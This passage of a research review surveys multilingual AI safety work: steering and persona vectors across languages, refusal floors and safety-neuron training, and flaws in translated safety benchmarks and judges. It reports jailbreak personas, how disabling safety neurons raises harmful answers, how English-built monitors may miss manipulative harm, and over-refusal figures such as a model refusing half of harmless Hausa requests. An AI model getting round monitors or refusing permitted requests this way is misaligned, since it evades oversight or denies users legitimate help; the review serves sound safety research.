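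English was a fairly poor source language. Over the three figures tested in all six languages, English directions in Qwen3 8B added an average of 7.2 points in the other five languages, while Bengali directions added 22.6. Part of this gap arises because Bengali barely responded to directions from other languages, and its average as a source excludes Bengali as a target. But if the source made no difference, the averages would be about 11.4 for English and 15.6 for Bengali, a much smaller gap, so the source does seem to matter. Kim and Kang reported the reverse for "evil" vectors, which transferred better from high-resource languages, so the best source language may depend on the property.

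Steering may have had a weak effect in Bengali because the models have limited ability to write figures of speech in the language. When explicitly told to use one, Qwen3 8B did so 21% of the time, compared with 61% for Ministral 3 8B, which also responded better to steering. The judge was also least accurate in Bengali.

These directions may also capture more than the figure of speech, since tweets and idioms differ from image captions in other ways. Liu and colleagues checked this in English and Chinese by steering with directions for the wrong figure. This raised the rate of the intended figure by 6.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the right direction, so most of the effect was not specific to the figure. The evidence for metaphor is stronger. In a small test, they built the direction from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and a literal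 version, and the Chinese direction raised the rate of metaphors in English from 30% to 83%. They did not run this test for irony or sarcasm. When they replaced the captions with other text from the figurative datasets, sarcasm did not increase in any of 12 language pairs.

Leino and Karlgren, in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, tested whole styles instead of individual characters. They built vectors from 157 English podcast excerpts, each rewritten in a formal style and an exaggeratedly jolly one, and applied them to a model trained on English and Finnish. A judge found the steered answer jollier than the unsteered one in 98% of English cases and 96% of Finnish ones. For a conversational style, the rates were 92% and 83%, and the steering sometimes damaged the Finnish grammar. The jolly examples are full of emoji, which need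 no translation. A cartoonish villain might likewise transfer more easily than a quietly manipulative one.

### Dialect, speech level and script

No published study seems to have extracted vectors for the same character trait in two registers of one language and compared them. The closest evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a version in standard American English.

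The models' sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) often changed with the dialect. To exclude translation errors, the researchers translated each standard version back into the dialect and kept only posts whose label was the same after back-translation. Among those that native speakers also found natural, 13% to 48% received a different label in standard English, depending on the model. The two highest figures come from models that often changed their label between two dialect versions of the same post, so some of their inconsistency is probably noise. The range for the other four models was 13% to 21%. Grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" was most strongly associated with a preference for standard English.

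A model that rates the same message as more negative in one dialect might also rate it as more hostile, though the study does not test character traits. It extracts a dialect direction by subtracting the average activation for standard English from the average for the dialect. Steering along this direction made the models 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to continue dialect text in dialect. Researchers could measure the cosine similarity between such a direction and an "evil" vector from the same model. If the similarity were well above zero, ordinary speech in the dialect would raise the model's "evil" score.

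The available evidence on honorific speech concerns behaviour, not activations. Korean traditionally has six speech levels, marked by verb endings. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, tests three of them, including a formal level for strangers and a casual one for close friends and family. Models understood single requests almost perfectly but differed much more in how well they controlled honorifics. In *The Honorific Effect* (2024), Japanese honorifics such as -san and -kun made a statistically significant difference to several models' physics explanations. Speech level can therefore change an answer's content as well as its verb endings, which makes speech level harder to separate from character.

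Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, or mix English into their sentences. Yoo and colleagues asked their translation model for standard varieties, such as Modern Standard Arabic, so their 31 axes don't cover this kind of text. Romanised words split into different tokens, and in the study's data the cosine with the English axis was lower for languages that needed more tokens per character.

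Researchers could isolate the effect of script fairly easily by converting Hindi answers with and without a trait to Latin letters and running the model over both versions. The words and register would stay the same, so any change in the vector or in the average projection would come from the script.

### Good manners that look like a bad trait

A trait vector can also raise false alarms when the personas used to build it differ in politeness as well as in the trait. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses a control persona that is direct and does not "soften corrections to please others". If researchers subtract the activations of such a persona from those of a sycophantic one, the resulting vector represents both gentle wording and agreement with false claims. Gentle wording is normal in many settings, such as a Japanese employee's email to a supervisor.

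Suppose the agreement part has length 4 and the gentle-wording part has length 3, at right angles to each other. The whole vector then has length 5. Compared with a blunt and accurate answer, the scores along it change as follows:

blunt agreement with a false claim: 4 × 4/5 = 3.2

gentle but accurate correction: 3 × 3/5 = 1.8

An honest answer in a polite register would raise the sycophancy score more than half as much as a bluntly worded sycophantic one. A detector with a threshold set on blunt English answers could therefore flag much of a model's ordinary Japanese. Steering against the sycophancy vector would also make the model ruder, and an English-speaking developer might not notice.

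The opposite error is also possible. Persian has a system of ritual politeness called taarof, in which people are expected to decline an offer before accepting it. In one example from *We Politely Insist* (2025), a colleague offers to share lunch and the model accepts at once, which counts as polite but breaks the custom. A model that followed the custom would first decline food its character was supposed to want, and a judge with a literal idea of honesty might call that deceptive.

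Developers could remove much of this confusion by collecting sycophantic and honest answers at both a formal and a casual level, then averaging the two differences:

v = ½ [(sycophantic formal − honest formal) + (sycophantic casual − honest casual)]

The general features of formal speech cancel within each bracket. If the two brackets point in very different directions, the trait itself depends on register, and a single vector will not cover both levels. Human raters could score the answers in each pair for formality, directness and softening phrases to check that they differ only in the trait. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) used these three scales to compare English emails with Japanese translations.

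### Pulling every language towards English

One way to avoid differences between languages is to make the model treat them all as it treats English. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured the harm this does to the model's knowledge. Some facts, such as the share of the human body that is water, should be the same in every language, but others, such as the emergency phone number, should not.

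Four methods of bringing languages closer together were tested on Gemma 3 12B in six languages. Three used further training, and the fourth steered the model towards English. All four raised average accuracy on shared knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered it on local questions, by up to 3.4 points. During training, the models also became more likely to choose the American or British answer to a question asked in another language.

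The researchers then compared two vectors. One is the average activation for English questions minus the average for the same questions in another language. The other is the average for questions that name a country minus the average for the same questions without the country, which pulls the model towards local answers. The vectors were closely aligned in the shallower of the model's 48 layers but came close to perpendicular in deeper ones, and closest at layer 28. Steering towards English helped most at layer 20, and steering towards local answers at layer 28.

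Steering along one of two perpendicular vectors doesn't move activations along the other, so it should be possible to adjust each separately at the deeper layers. Han and colleagues steered towards English at layer 20 and towards local answers at layer 28, and did better on both kinds of question than with English steering alone. But the models that training had aligned most strongly recovered less, so some of the local knowledge may be lost.

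The right angle is weaker evidence than it may seem, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. It also applies to only one layer, and later layers can mix the two directions again. The overlap at layer 20 is more of a concern, since the English push works best there.

These results concern facts, and no equivalent measurement seems to exist for character. Language mostly cancels out when researchers compute a trait vector, so subtracting an "evil" vector is not the same as pulling a model towards English. Training or steering a model to match its English behaviour in other languages carries a greater risk, because it could remove local ways of disagreeing, giving advice or showing respect along with harmful answers. A difference from English, such as the unusual Chinese Assistant Axis, is not in itself a fault.

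Developers could limit the damage by removing the local part of a correction. If c is the correction and w the local direction, both of length 1, they would use

c − (c·w)w

With a cosine of 0.3 between them, this keeps √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 95% of the correction's length. Native speakers would still need to judge whether the answers had become safer without starting to sound foreign.

### Villains and tricksters from other traditions

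Yoo and colleagues measured the Assistant persona in 31 languages but did not test characters native to those languages' cultures. They translated an English list of 30 roles, most of them ordinary occupations or social types. The list has no outright villain, and although it includes a genie and a shaman, their descriptions were written in English first. They also told the translation model to preserve the directness and formality of the English. The harmful character in their jailbreak was European in every language, a fictional amoral chatbot created by Niccolò Machiavelli.

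The axes could therefore agree partly because the same characters were used in every language. Anansi, the spider of Akan stories in Ghana, cheats his neighbours in some tales and outwits the powerful in others. The English list does not test whether a model answering in Twi as Anansi would move along the same direction as one playing a hacker or a provocateur. Rewording harmful requests in local terms made little difference to the models' internal signal in the four African languages, but that is a much smaller change than giving the model a different character.

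Models also play some harmful characters badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, from moral heroes to villains. LLM judges deducted points when a model acted out of character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Models did worst on traits such as deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression.

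An "evil" vector extracted from such role-play may mostly capture aggression, and so miss a character who does harm through flattery or false promises. This would be a problem in English too, but could be worse for traditions where the typical wrongdoer is a trickster. Many tricksters would count as selfish rather than malicious on this scale, and the scores drop most between flawed but good characters and selfish ones.

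A model may also lack information about the characters. Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, wrote 809 multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural beings of Japanese folklore. Models trained on Japanese text answered more accurately than models trained mainly on English. If a model has little information about a character, its attempt to play that character is weak evidence of how it represents that kind of harm.

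The language in which a model learned about a character may also matter. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) studied models learning a new language through further training. Cultural knowledge transferred in both directions between English and other high-resource languages, but between English and low-resource languages it transferred mainly into English. A model that learned about Anansi from Twi stories may therefore be able to play him in English, while one that learned about him from English text may fail in Twi. Researchers should test both languages before concluding that a model lacks the character.

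Knowing more about a character doesn't always make a model's role-play more faithful. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 characters from five regions, checking for errors such as a historical figure claiming to know about modern technology. Models often accepted that a character could not know something and then answered the question anyway. This happened in 50% of cases for American and British characters and 58% for Spanish ones, but only 39% for Korean and 40% for Indonesian ones. One possible reason is that models know more about well-documented characters and have more difficulty suppressing that knowledge. The benchmark does not test characters' morals, so it cannot show whether villains from these regions share a persona direction.

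### Building a persona vector from native characters

To find out whether the English list misses anything, researchers could start by asking people who grew up with the stories to choose perhaps eight harmful characters for each language. These people would describe each character in that language and explain what makes the character harmful. For a trickster, they would also decide which tales involve real harm. The group could be similar to the one Han and colleagues used for CHARM, in which two native reviewers checked the material for each region.

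Each harmful character needs a harmless counterpart from the same stories who speaks at the same level of formality. Otherwise the vector could mostly separate folk tales from everyday advice, much as the figurative directions partly separated other writing from image captions. The model would answer the same everyday questions twice, once as each character, and native speakers would grade the answers. If the model played the characters badly, native speakers could write the answers instead.

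This gives a native vector n, which researchers can compare with a vector t made from translated English villains and the same questions. With both rescaled to length 1, n splits into a part along t and a remainder r:

n = (n·t)t + r, where |r| = √(1 − (n·t)²)

Even at a cosine of 0.8, r is 0.6 times as long as n. Some of r will be noise, so researchers would need to repeat both extractions and correct the cosine as for Swahili. They could then steer a well-behaved model with t and r separately, at equal strength, and compare the effects with those of random vectors. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for figures of speech and found that the part of a direction not shared with other languages worked less well than the whole direction in all 24 combinations of model and language.

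If t alone produces the kinds of harm that native readers recognise and r does nothing, the translated list was probably good enough. If r also produces harm, such as friendly advice that leads the user into a trap, a monitor built from English villains misses some kinds of harm. Researchers could measure this by setting the monitor's threshold on ordinary answers in that language and counting how many of the native villains' answers it misses. They should run the same test on the harmless characters, because a monitor could catch the villains simply by flagging every folk tale.

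## Safety corrections made in English and checked in other languages

Safety correction methods differ in how much data they need in languages other than English. Some derive a correction from English prompts alone and apply it unchanged in other languages. Others also need translated prompts, and some need translated answers as well. Methods that need less translated data are easier to use for the many languages with almost no safety data. Most tests of these methods count how often a model refuses harmful requests, so the results are better evidence about refusal than about character.

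### An English refusal floor in African languages

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) used no training data from the target languages. The method extracts a refusal direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and sets a floor along it, much as capping does along the Assistant Axis. Faruna tested the method in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Swahili, Arabic and Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers.

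In Llama 3.1 70B, refusals of harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in the four Nigerian languages. But Faruna did not measure how often this model then refused harmless requests, and the smaller Llama 3 8B refused nearly all harmless requests under the same method. The results for Qwen2.5 7B are more complete. The table gives refusal rates at the highest floor tested, calculated from the published gains.

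| | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

In Igbo and Igala, the corrected model told harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. In Hausa it simply refused about half of everything.

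A fixed floor can cause this by itself. Suppose a harmful request scores 8 along the refusal direction and a harmless one scores 2. A floor of 10 raises both to 10, so they no longer differ along that direction. Aziz and colleagues' few-shot classifier reduces this problem by deciding which requests to steer, but it needs 64 examples from the target language.

Many of the new refusals were also not genuine. An annotator read 128 answers and found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly deflected the request by saying they were unsure about the language. The gains in the table are therefore upper limits. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine.

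In Arabic, the correction made Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B refuse fewer harmful requests. Faruna attributes this to a mismatch between the English and Arabic representations. In Llama 3 8B, the average activations for harmful prompts in the two languages had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. But the similarity between English and Yoruba was even lower, at 0.05, and the correction increased refusals in Yoruba. Average activations also reflect other differences between languages, so the cosine similarity between their refusal directions would be a better test.

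Some of the figures for Llama 3 8B cannot be right. One table shows a gain of 21 points in Arabic, where the model already refused 90% of harmful requests and so could gain at most 10. The study is small and has a single author, so the failure in Arabic needs to be replicated before anyone attributes it to the language.

Faruna also replaced the difference-of-means direction in Llama 3 8B with a single sparse-autoencoder feature. Refusals of harmful requests rose by as much as 70 points in Igbo but only 6 in Yoruba. The feature disturbed the model's output less than the direction did, but Faruna did not count false refusals with it. On a general knowledge test in English, the floor lowered the three smaller models' scores by less than one percentage point. This English result is weak evidence about ordinary answers in Hausa, where half the harmless requests were refused.

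### Safety components shared with English

Unlike a floor, training can change how a model processes a language. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages, so that they could train only those parts.

The researchers treated each row or column of an attention layer's weight matrices as a neuron, and measured how much the model's output changed when they switched it off. In each language, they ranked neurons by their effect on 802 jailbreak prompts with refusals and took the top 3% in each layer. They then dropped any neuron that was also in the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary prompts. The two lists overlapped by more than 90%, so under 0.3% of neurons remained. A shared safety neuron is one that remains for both English and another language.

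Switching off a language's safety neurons raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 67% on translated AdvBench prompts, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. When Zhang and colleagues switched off only the safety neurons that other languages share with English, the rate in those languages rose from 34% to 41%. They conclude that these languages rely strictly on the shared neurons. But this rise is much smaller than the 37 points for the full set, which suggests that much of the refusal mechanism lies outside the shared neurons.

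Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, examined the feed-forward layers instead and linked safety neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways. They linked two neurons if the pair tended to be active together more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or if setting the earlier neuron to its usual value for harmless prompts clearly changed the later one.

Disrupting the pathways shared with English had a larger effect than switching off the shared attention neurons. It raised the rate of harmful answers to the translated AdvBench prompts from 31% to 53% in Llama and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B. The shared part of refusal may therefore depend more on feed-forward layers than on attention, although the two teams also disabled neurons in different ways.

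Both teams then translated English jailbreak prompts and refusals into other languages and trained the models on all the versions together. They updated only the English safety neurons or pathways, which hold between 0.46% and 0.71% of a model's parameters. They wanted harmful prompts in other languages, such as Bengali, to activate more of the components that already produce refusals in English.

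Harmful answers fell sharply in lower-resource languages. The tests used the translated AdvBench prompts and MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' multilingual collection. After Zhang and colleagues' training, Llama's rate of harmful answers in Bengali fell from 66–73%, depending on the benchmark, to 6% or less. With the pathway method, the Bengali rate fell from 40–50% to 2–11%, and the Swahili rate from 38–49% to 1–6%. The unmodified model's starting rates in Bengali differed considerably between the two studies, so only the changes within each study are comparable.

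Much of the benefit also reached languages left out of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama without Bengali, its rate in Bengali still fell to 13–15%. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B while omitting Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali in turn, and the average rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. The models in these tests were still trained on several languages besides English, so the results support multilingual training more than English-only training.

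The choice of components may matter less than the two papers suggest. In Miao and colleagues' comparison, ordinary LoRA training did as well as the pathway method on MultiJail in Gemma, with 2.5% harmful answers, and nearly as well in Llama, with 5.9% against 5.0%. The gap was large only in Qwen3, at 24.9% against 8.3%. The LoRA runs also used a higher learning rate and more passes through the data, which could explain some of that gap.

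### Training on English examples alone

Both teams repeated their training with only English examples, again changing only the selected components. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail.

| | Before | English examples only | Examples in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Neurons, Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
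| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Pathways, Qwen3 8B | 15.2% or 22.8% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

The last row has two starting rates because Miao and colleagues seem to have swapped Qwen's figures for the two benchmarks. English-only training did not help on MultiJail, whichever rate is correct.

The results for Gemma conflict. On the translated AdvBench prompts, English-only training of the neurons raised harmful answers from 7.8% to 42.9%, while English-only training of the pathways lowered them from 3.8% to 1.2%. The rise means that the neuron training damaged the model's existing safety, because a failure to transfer would have left the rate about the same. Attention weights may be riskier to change than feed-forward weights, or one training run may have gone wrong.

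In five of six comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, training randomly chosen neurons on the multilingual examples led to fewer harmful answers than training the safety neurons on English examples. A developer with limited time would probably do better to collect examples in more languages than to search for safety neurons.

Miao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why English examples alone are unreliable. Let g_E and g_B be the gradients of the safety loss for English and Bengali, restricted to the shared components. A gradient describes how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights the opposite way. After one small step of size η, the change in the Bengali loss is approximately

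−η (g_B·g_E + a|g_B|²)

where a is the weight given to Bengali examples. English-only training sets a to 0, so the outcome depends entirely on whether the two gradients agree.

Suppose both gradients have length 1. English-only training then lowers the Bengali loss by 0.2η if their cosine is 0.2, and raises it by 0.1η if their cosine is −0.1. Adding Bengali examples at full weight (a = 1) lowers the loss by a further η whatever the cosine, so the total drop is 1.2η in the first case and 0.9η in the second.

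As a partial check, the researchers compared how strongly each neuron on the shared pathways separates harmful from harmless prompts in English and in the other languages. The pattern in every other language resembled the English one, usually more closely in languages with more pretraining text. This similarity leaves Qwen's failure on MultiJail unexplained, since the formula suggests English-only training should have helped at least a little. But the check used activations instead of gradients, and the formula covers only a single small step.

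The neuron and pathway experiments changed under 1% of each model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method to compare English-only and multilingual data. The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusal direction had been removed and taught them to refuse again with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Each training example paired a refusal with a harmful answer. The full dataset, RefusEU, has 34,668 examples split equally among 12 European languages. Other training runs used fewer languages or only English.

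English-only training did not make the models safe in the other languages, even for the kinds of harm it covered. Multilingual training improved safety without lowering scores on a multilingual knowledge test. All 12 languages use the Latin alphabet and most have plenty of online text, so the failure can't be explained by an unfamiliar script or a severe lack of data.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* is useful evidence because it varies the training languages in a controlled way and includes a large model. But its English training had to rebuild a missing ability, while most developers want to extend one that already works in English. A model that starts with that ability might show more transfer to other languages.

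When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a developer can translate the prompt in a safety example but leave the reasoning in English. Al Sahili's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes an experiment on this from a five-week training programme in 2026. Translating the reasoning as well led to safer models than English-only training, often even on English tests. The project was short, so its results are only suggestive, and the gain in English especially needs replicating. The translations may have helped by making the training data more varied.

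### Using less data from other languages

Translated refusals are cheap for Italian but not for Igala, where machine translation is poor and few people are available to check it. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, need translated prompts but no answers in low-resource languages. They add a consistency loss to ordinary safety training in one language. In outline, training then minimises

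safety loss + λ × (1 − collinearity)

where λ sets the importance of consistency. Collinearity is high when the model's representations of one prompt in several languages lie close to a single line. A simple measure is the share of their total squared length that lies along the best such line. For two vectors of length 1 with a positive cosine c, that share is (1 + c)/2. It is 0.7 at a cosine of 0.4 and reaches 1 when the vectors point the same way.

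As the representations become more similar across languages, a change that makes the model refuse an English prompt should increasingly affect its translations too. Bu and colleagues report that their method made models with different architectures safer across languages, with limited effect on general ability. It also worked with more than one kind of safety training and transferred better to other languages and tasks.

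Collinearity does not guarantee equal protection, however. If an English prompt has a length of 10 along the shared line and its Hausa translation has a length of 4, the two are collinear, but the Hausa prompt could still fall below the level that triggers a refusal. Aligning languages can also make models worse at local questions. Han and colleagues found this effect with other ways of bringing languages closer together, so developers who use a consistency loss should test for it.

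*MPO* (2025) uses English mainly as a standard for other languages. The method measures how much more strongly a model favours a safe answer over a harmful one in its safest language, usually English. It then trains the model to favour safe answers as strongly in the others. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this training lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers to the Bengali prompts in MultiJail from 66% to 12%.

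*MPO* depends on a good standard. It brought no meaningful improvement when the standard came from Arabic, the model's second-safest language, or from Swahili or Bengali. A developer who relies on this method therefore needs to make the model safe in English first, and any gap in the English safety training is likely to reappear in other languages.

It may also be possible to avoid retraining, which would take much less compute. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* describes a method that directly calculates a change to the weights of a model's safety neurons to reduce the safety gap between low-resource languages and English. But edits to facts transferred poorly between Chinese and English, so safety edits need behavioural tests in each language.

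### Side effects outside English

A correction can also worsen a model's performance in another language without changing its performance in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes another method that needs multilingual prompts but no supplied answers. It also compares how several kinds of safety training affect performance on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5 7B solved in four of those languages.

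| | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 90.0 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 14.0 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 91.2 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 6.4 |
| After DPO | 91.2 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 10.4 |

A developer who tested only in English would see a slight improvement from ordinary fine-tuning and miss the collapse in Thai. DPO did far less damage, so both the training method and the data matter. A collapse like this could also make the model look safer in Thai than it is.

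Training only selected components seems to limit such damage. Zhang and colleagues report that full training lowered Gemma's average score on a five-language knowledge test from 79% to 13%, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79%. Guessing would score well above 13%, so the fully trained model had probably stopped answering in the expected format. Full training might have looked less destructive with better settings.

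Miao and colleagues tested for false refusals with XSTest, a collection of harmless English prompts that sound dangerous. After pathway training, false refusals fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. In other languages, they measured refusals on ordinary exam questions, and the rate stayed below 0.6%. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so this test could miss a refusal when a Bengali speaker asks how to kill a computer process.

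Safety training doesn't have to make models refuse more harmless prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* tests multilingual training on examples generated from templates, and measures false refusals with harmless prompts that differ only slightly from harmful ones. In English, the training reduced these refusals from 20.8% to 6.2% in Apertus and from 6.4% to 5.8% in Llama. In other languages too, minimal pairs like these would be a better test of false refusals than exam questions.

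Instructions can also have uneven effects across languages. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) examines groups of interacting models in 16 languages. An instruction intended to improve the models' alignment worsened the study's main index in eight languages, including Chinese, Arabic, French and Japanese. However, the instruction failed checks for its intended immediate effect in all three models tested, so the cause is unclear. The result supports testing safety instructions in each language, but it does not show that these eight languages resist correction in general.

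### Repairing a persona

None of these studies tried to repair a model that had become misaligned through training. Yoo and colleagues came closest by steering along the English Assistant Axis, but the harmful persona in their study came from a jailbreak, which left the model's weights unchanged.

Refusal is in some ways easier to correct than character. A refusal is short and takes much the same form in every language, so a translated refusal is a reasonable training example. A model has to show good character in long answers about money, family or illness, where translated examples could teach it foreign manners along with honesty. But a misaligned persona may come from a single change in layers that all languages share, and reversing that change could improve the model's behavior in every language.

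The simplest repair is brief retraining on good data, such as the roughly 120 examples of secure code that repaired Wang and colleagues' model. Under Miao and colleagues' formula, whether such a repair also works in Hausa depends on how well the English and Hausa gradients agree. They might agree better for code than for health advice, because code looks much the same whatever language the user writes in. Native speakers could also write 120 good answers in Hausa fairly quickly, and the refusal results suggest these would be more dependable than extra English ones.

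In preventative steering, which acts earlier, developers add the harmful direction to the activations while the model trains on suspect data, and stop when training ends. Because the added direction already makes the bad answers more likely, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. If this worked perfectly in English, the model would learn no harmful shift that could carry over to Hausa. If it worked only partly, whatever shift the model did learn might still carry over.

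An inoculation prompt is an instruction, added to the training examples, that asks for the bad behaviour. The model is then more likely to associate the behaviour with the instruction and less likely to adopt it generally. An English instruction could fail in Hausa if the model misbehaves there without any instruction, or if a harmless Hausa request with a similar meaning to the instruction triggers the behaviour.

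Researchers could compare the three repairs by fine-tuning copies of one multilingual model on the same harmful English data. For each repair, they would test an English version and a version spread over several languages, with the same total number of examples and at least one language left out. They would need to count misaligned answers and measure performance on ordinary tasks in every language.

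## How far safety tests can be trusted outside English

To find out whether a repair works in every language, researchers have to count misaligned answers in each one. The count can fall because the model has improved or because the test misses more of the bad answers. Most tests outside English use prompts translated from English. The model answers them, a judge grades the answers, and the researchers use the grades to calculate the rate of misaligned answers. Each step can introduce errors, which are often larger in some languages than in others.

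### What the prompts cover

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 for safety and ten for general ability. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Researchers therefore already know how to collect good material in these languages, but have used that knowledge less for safety.

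Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The 27 safety benchmarks scored lowest for covering dialects and mixed languages, averaging 0.44, and 18 of them covered neither. They averaged 0.81 for including local kinds of harm. IndoSafety, for example, has a category that the standard Western lists lack, for misinterpretations of Pancasila, Indonesia's national philosophy. The scores are approximate, because when the second author rescored 12 benchmarks, only 51% of the scores matched exactly.

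Only five safety benchmarks systematically measure how often models reject harmless prompts. One of them, LinguaSafe, found that Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to treat harmless prompts as harmful. A test using only harmful prompts would have shown just the first result, making Claude look safer in those languages.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies chosen from about 1,500 search results. It found that most datasets are still made by translation and that African languages have far fewer benchmarks than other regions. One study it cites found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, responding in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A benchmark translated from English is unlikely to mention those products. The review covers only studies written in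 English, so it may miss some local work.

A third review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), has a similar result for languages in general. It examined 43 studies whose datasets cover 111 languages. About 90% of the datasets include at least one of the best-resourced languages, but only 8% include any language with almost no digital presence.

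### Translation errors

Many studies use MultiJail, which native speakers translated for Deng and colleagues. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked other native speakers to rate all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters found noticeable problems in 106 of them (11%) and considered 40 of these poor or unintelligible. For example, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up in the Bengali version, and in Chinese a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

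These mistakes can make models look more dangerous, even though they make a request less harmful. The judge marked 57% of answers to the Bengali car question as unsafe, many more than expected from the models' English answers. This is possibly because the models answered what had become a fairly innocent question, and the judge counted any answer as a failure.

Bad translations mostly affected a few extreme results. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in another language than in English. Yoo and colleagues used the same requests to test steering with the Assistant Axis. Translation errors should largely cancel in their comparisons of two axes within one language, because both tests use the same translations, but not in their comparisons between languages.

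Some of the English originals are also not clearly harmful. An LLM rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. The test still counts refusing such a request as safe behavior.

Researchers can avoid translation by writing prompts directly in each language. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) did this for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, using 14 prompts in each language and English counterparts with the same harmful aims. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the English prompts, 55% of those in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

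The gap probably has several causes besides language. The English prompts are blunt, while many of the others present the request as folklore, history or fiction, a framing that can weaken refusals in English too. Faruna identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so a longer refusal in Yoruba would count as compliance.

The samples are also very small. Five refusals out of 14 (36%) are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16% and 61%, and eight out of 14 (57%) with one between 33% and 79%. The results therefore cannot establish that Yoruba speakers are better protected than Igala speakers. There is a smaller problem with the study's measure of lost refusal, which Faruna defines as

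1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90 ≈ 0.61, but the published figure is 0.55, the difference between the two rates (0.90 − 0.35).

### Answers that are safe by accident

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) found many answers that were too confused to be dangerous. AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages and had people review the answers in each language. Invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, one model wrote a muddled passage about a film star, then switched to English to describe where Reese Witherspoon was born.

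The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise for awkward cases like this. Tests of corrections need a similar label to separate damage from real improvement.

Confusion seems to be less common in larger commercial models. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM look for signs that xAI's Grok models had failed to understand requests in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. It found such signs in 2.2% of answers, and excluding those answers changed the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point in each language. However, they told the LLM to accept any answer that engaged with the subject, so it would have missed cases where a model recognised the topic but misunderstood the request.

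### Errors by the judge

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers in both English and another language. In English it catches 95% of misaligned answers, but in the other language it catches only 60%. The rate it reports is

reported rate = (true rate × share caught) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

In this invented example, the two languages look almost the same:

| | English | Other language |
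|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly misaligned | 6% | 10% |
| Share of those the judge catches | 95% | 60% |
| Good answers the judge wrongly flags | 2% | 2% |
| Misalignment rate the judge reports | 7.6% | 7.8% |

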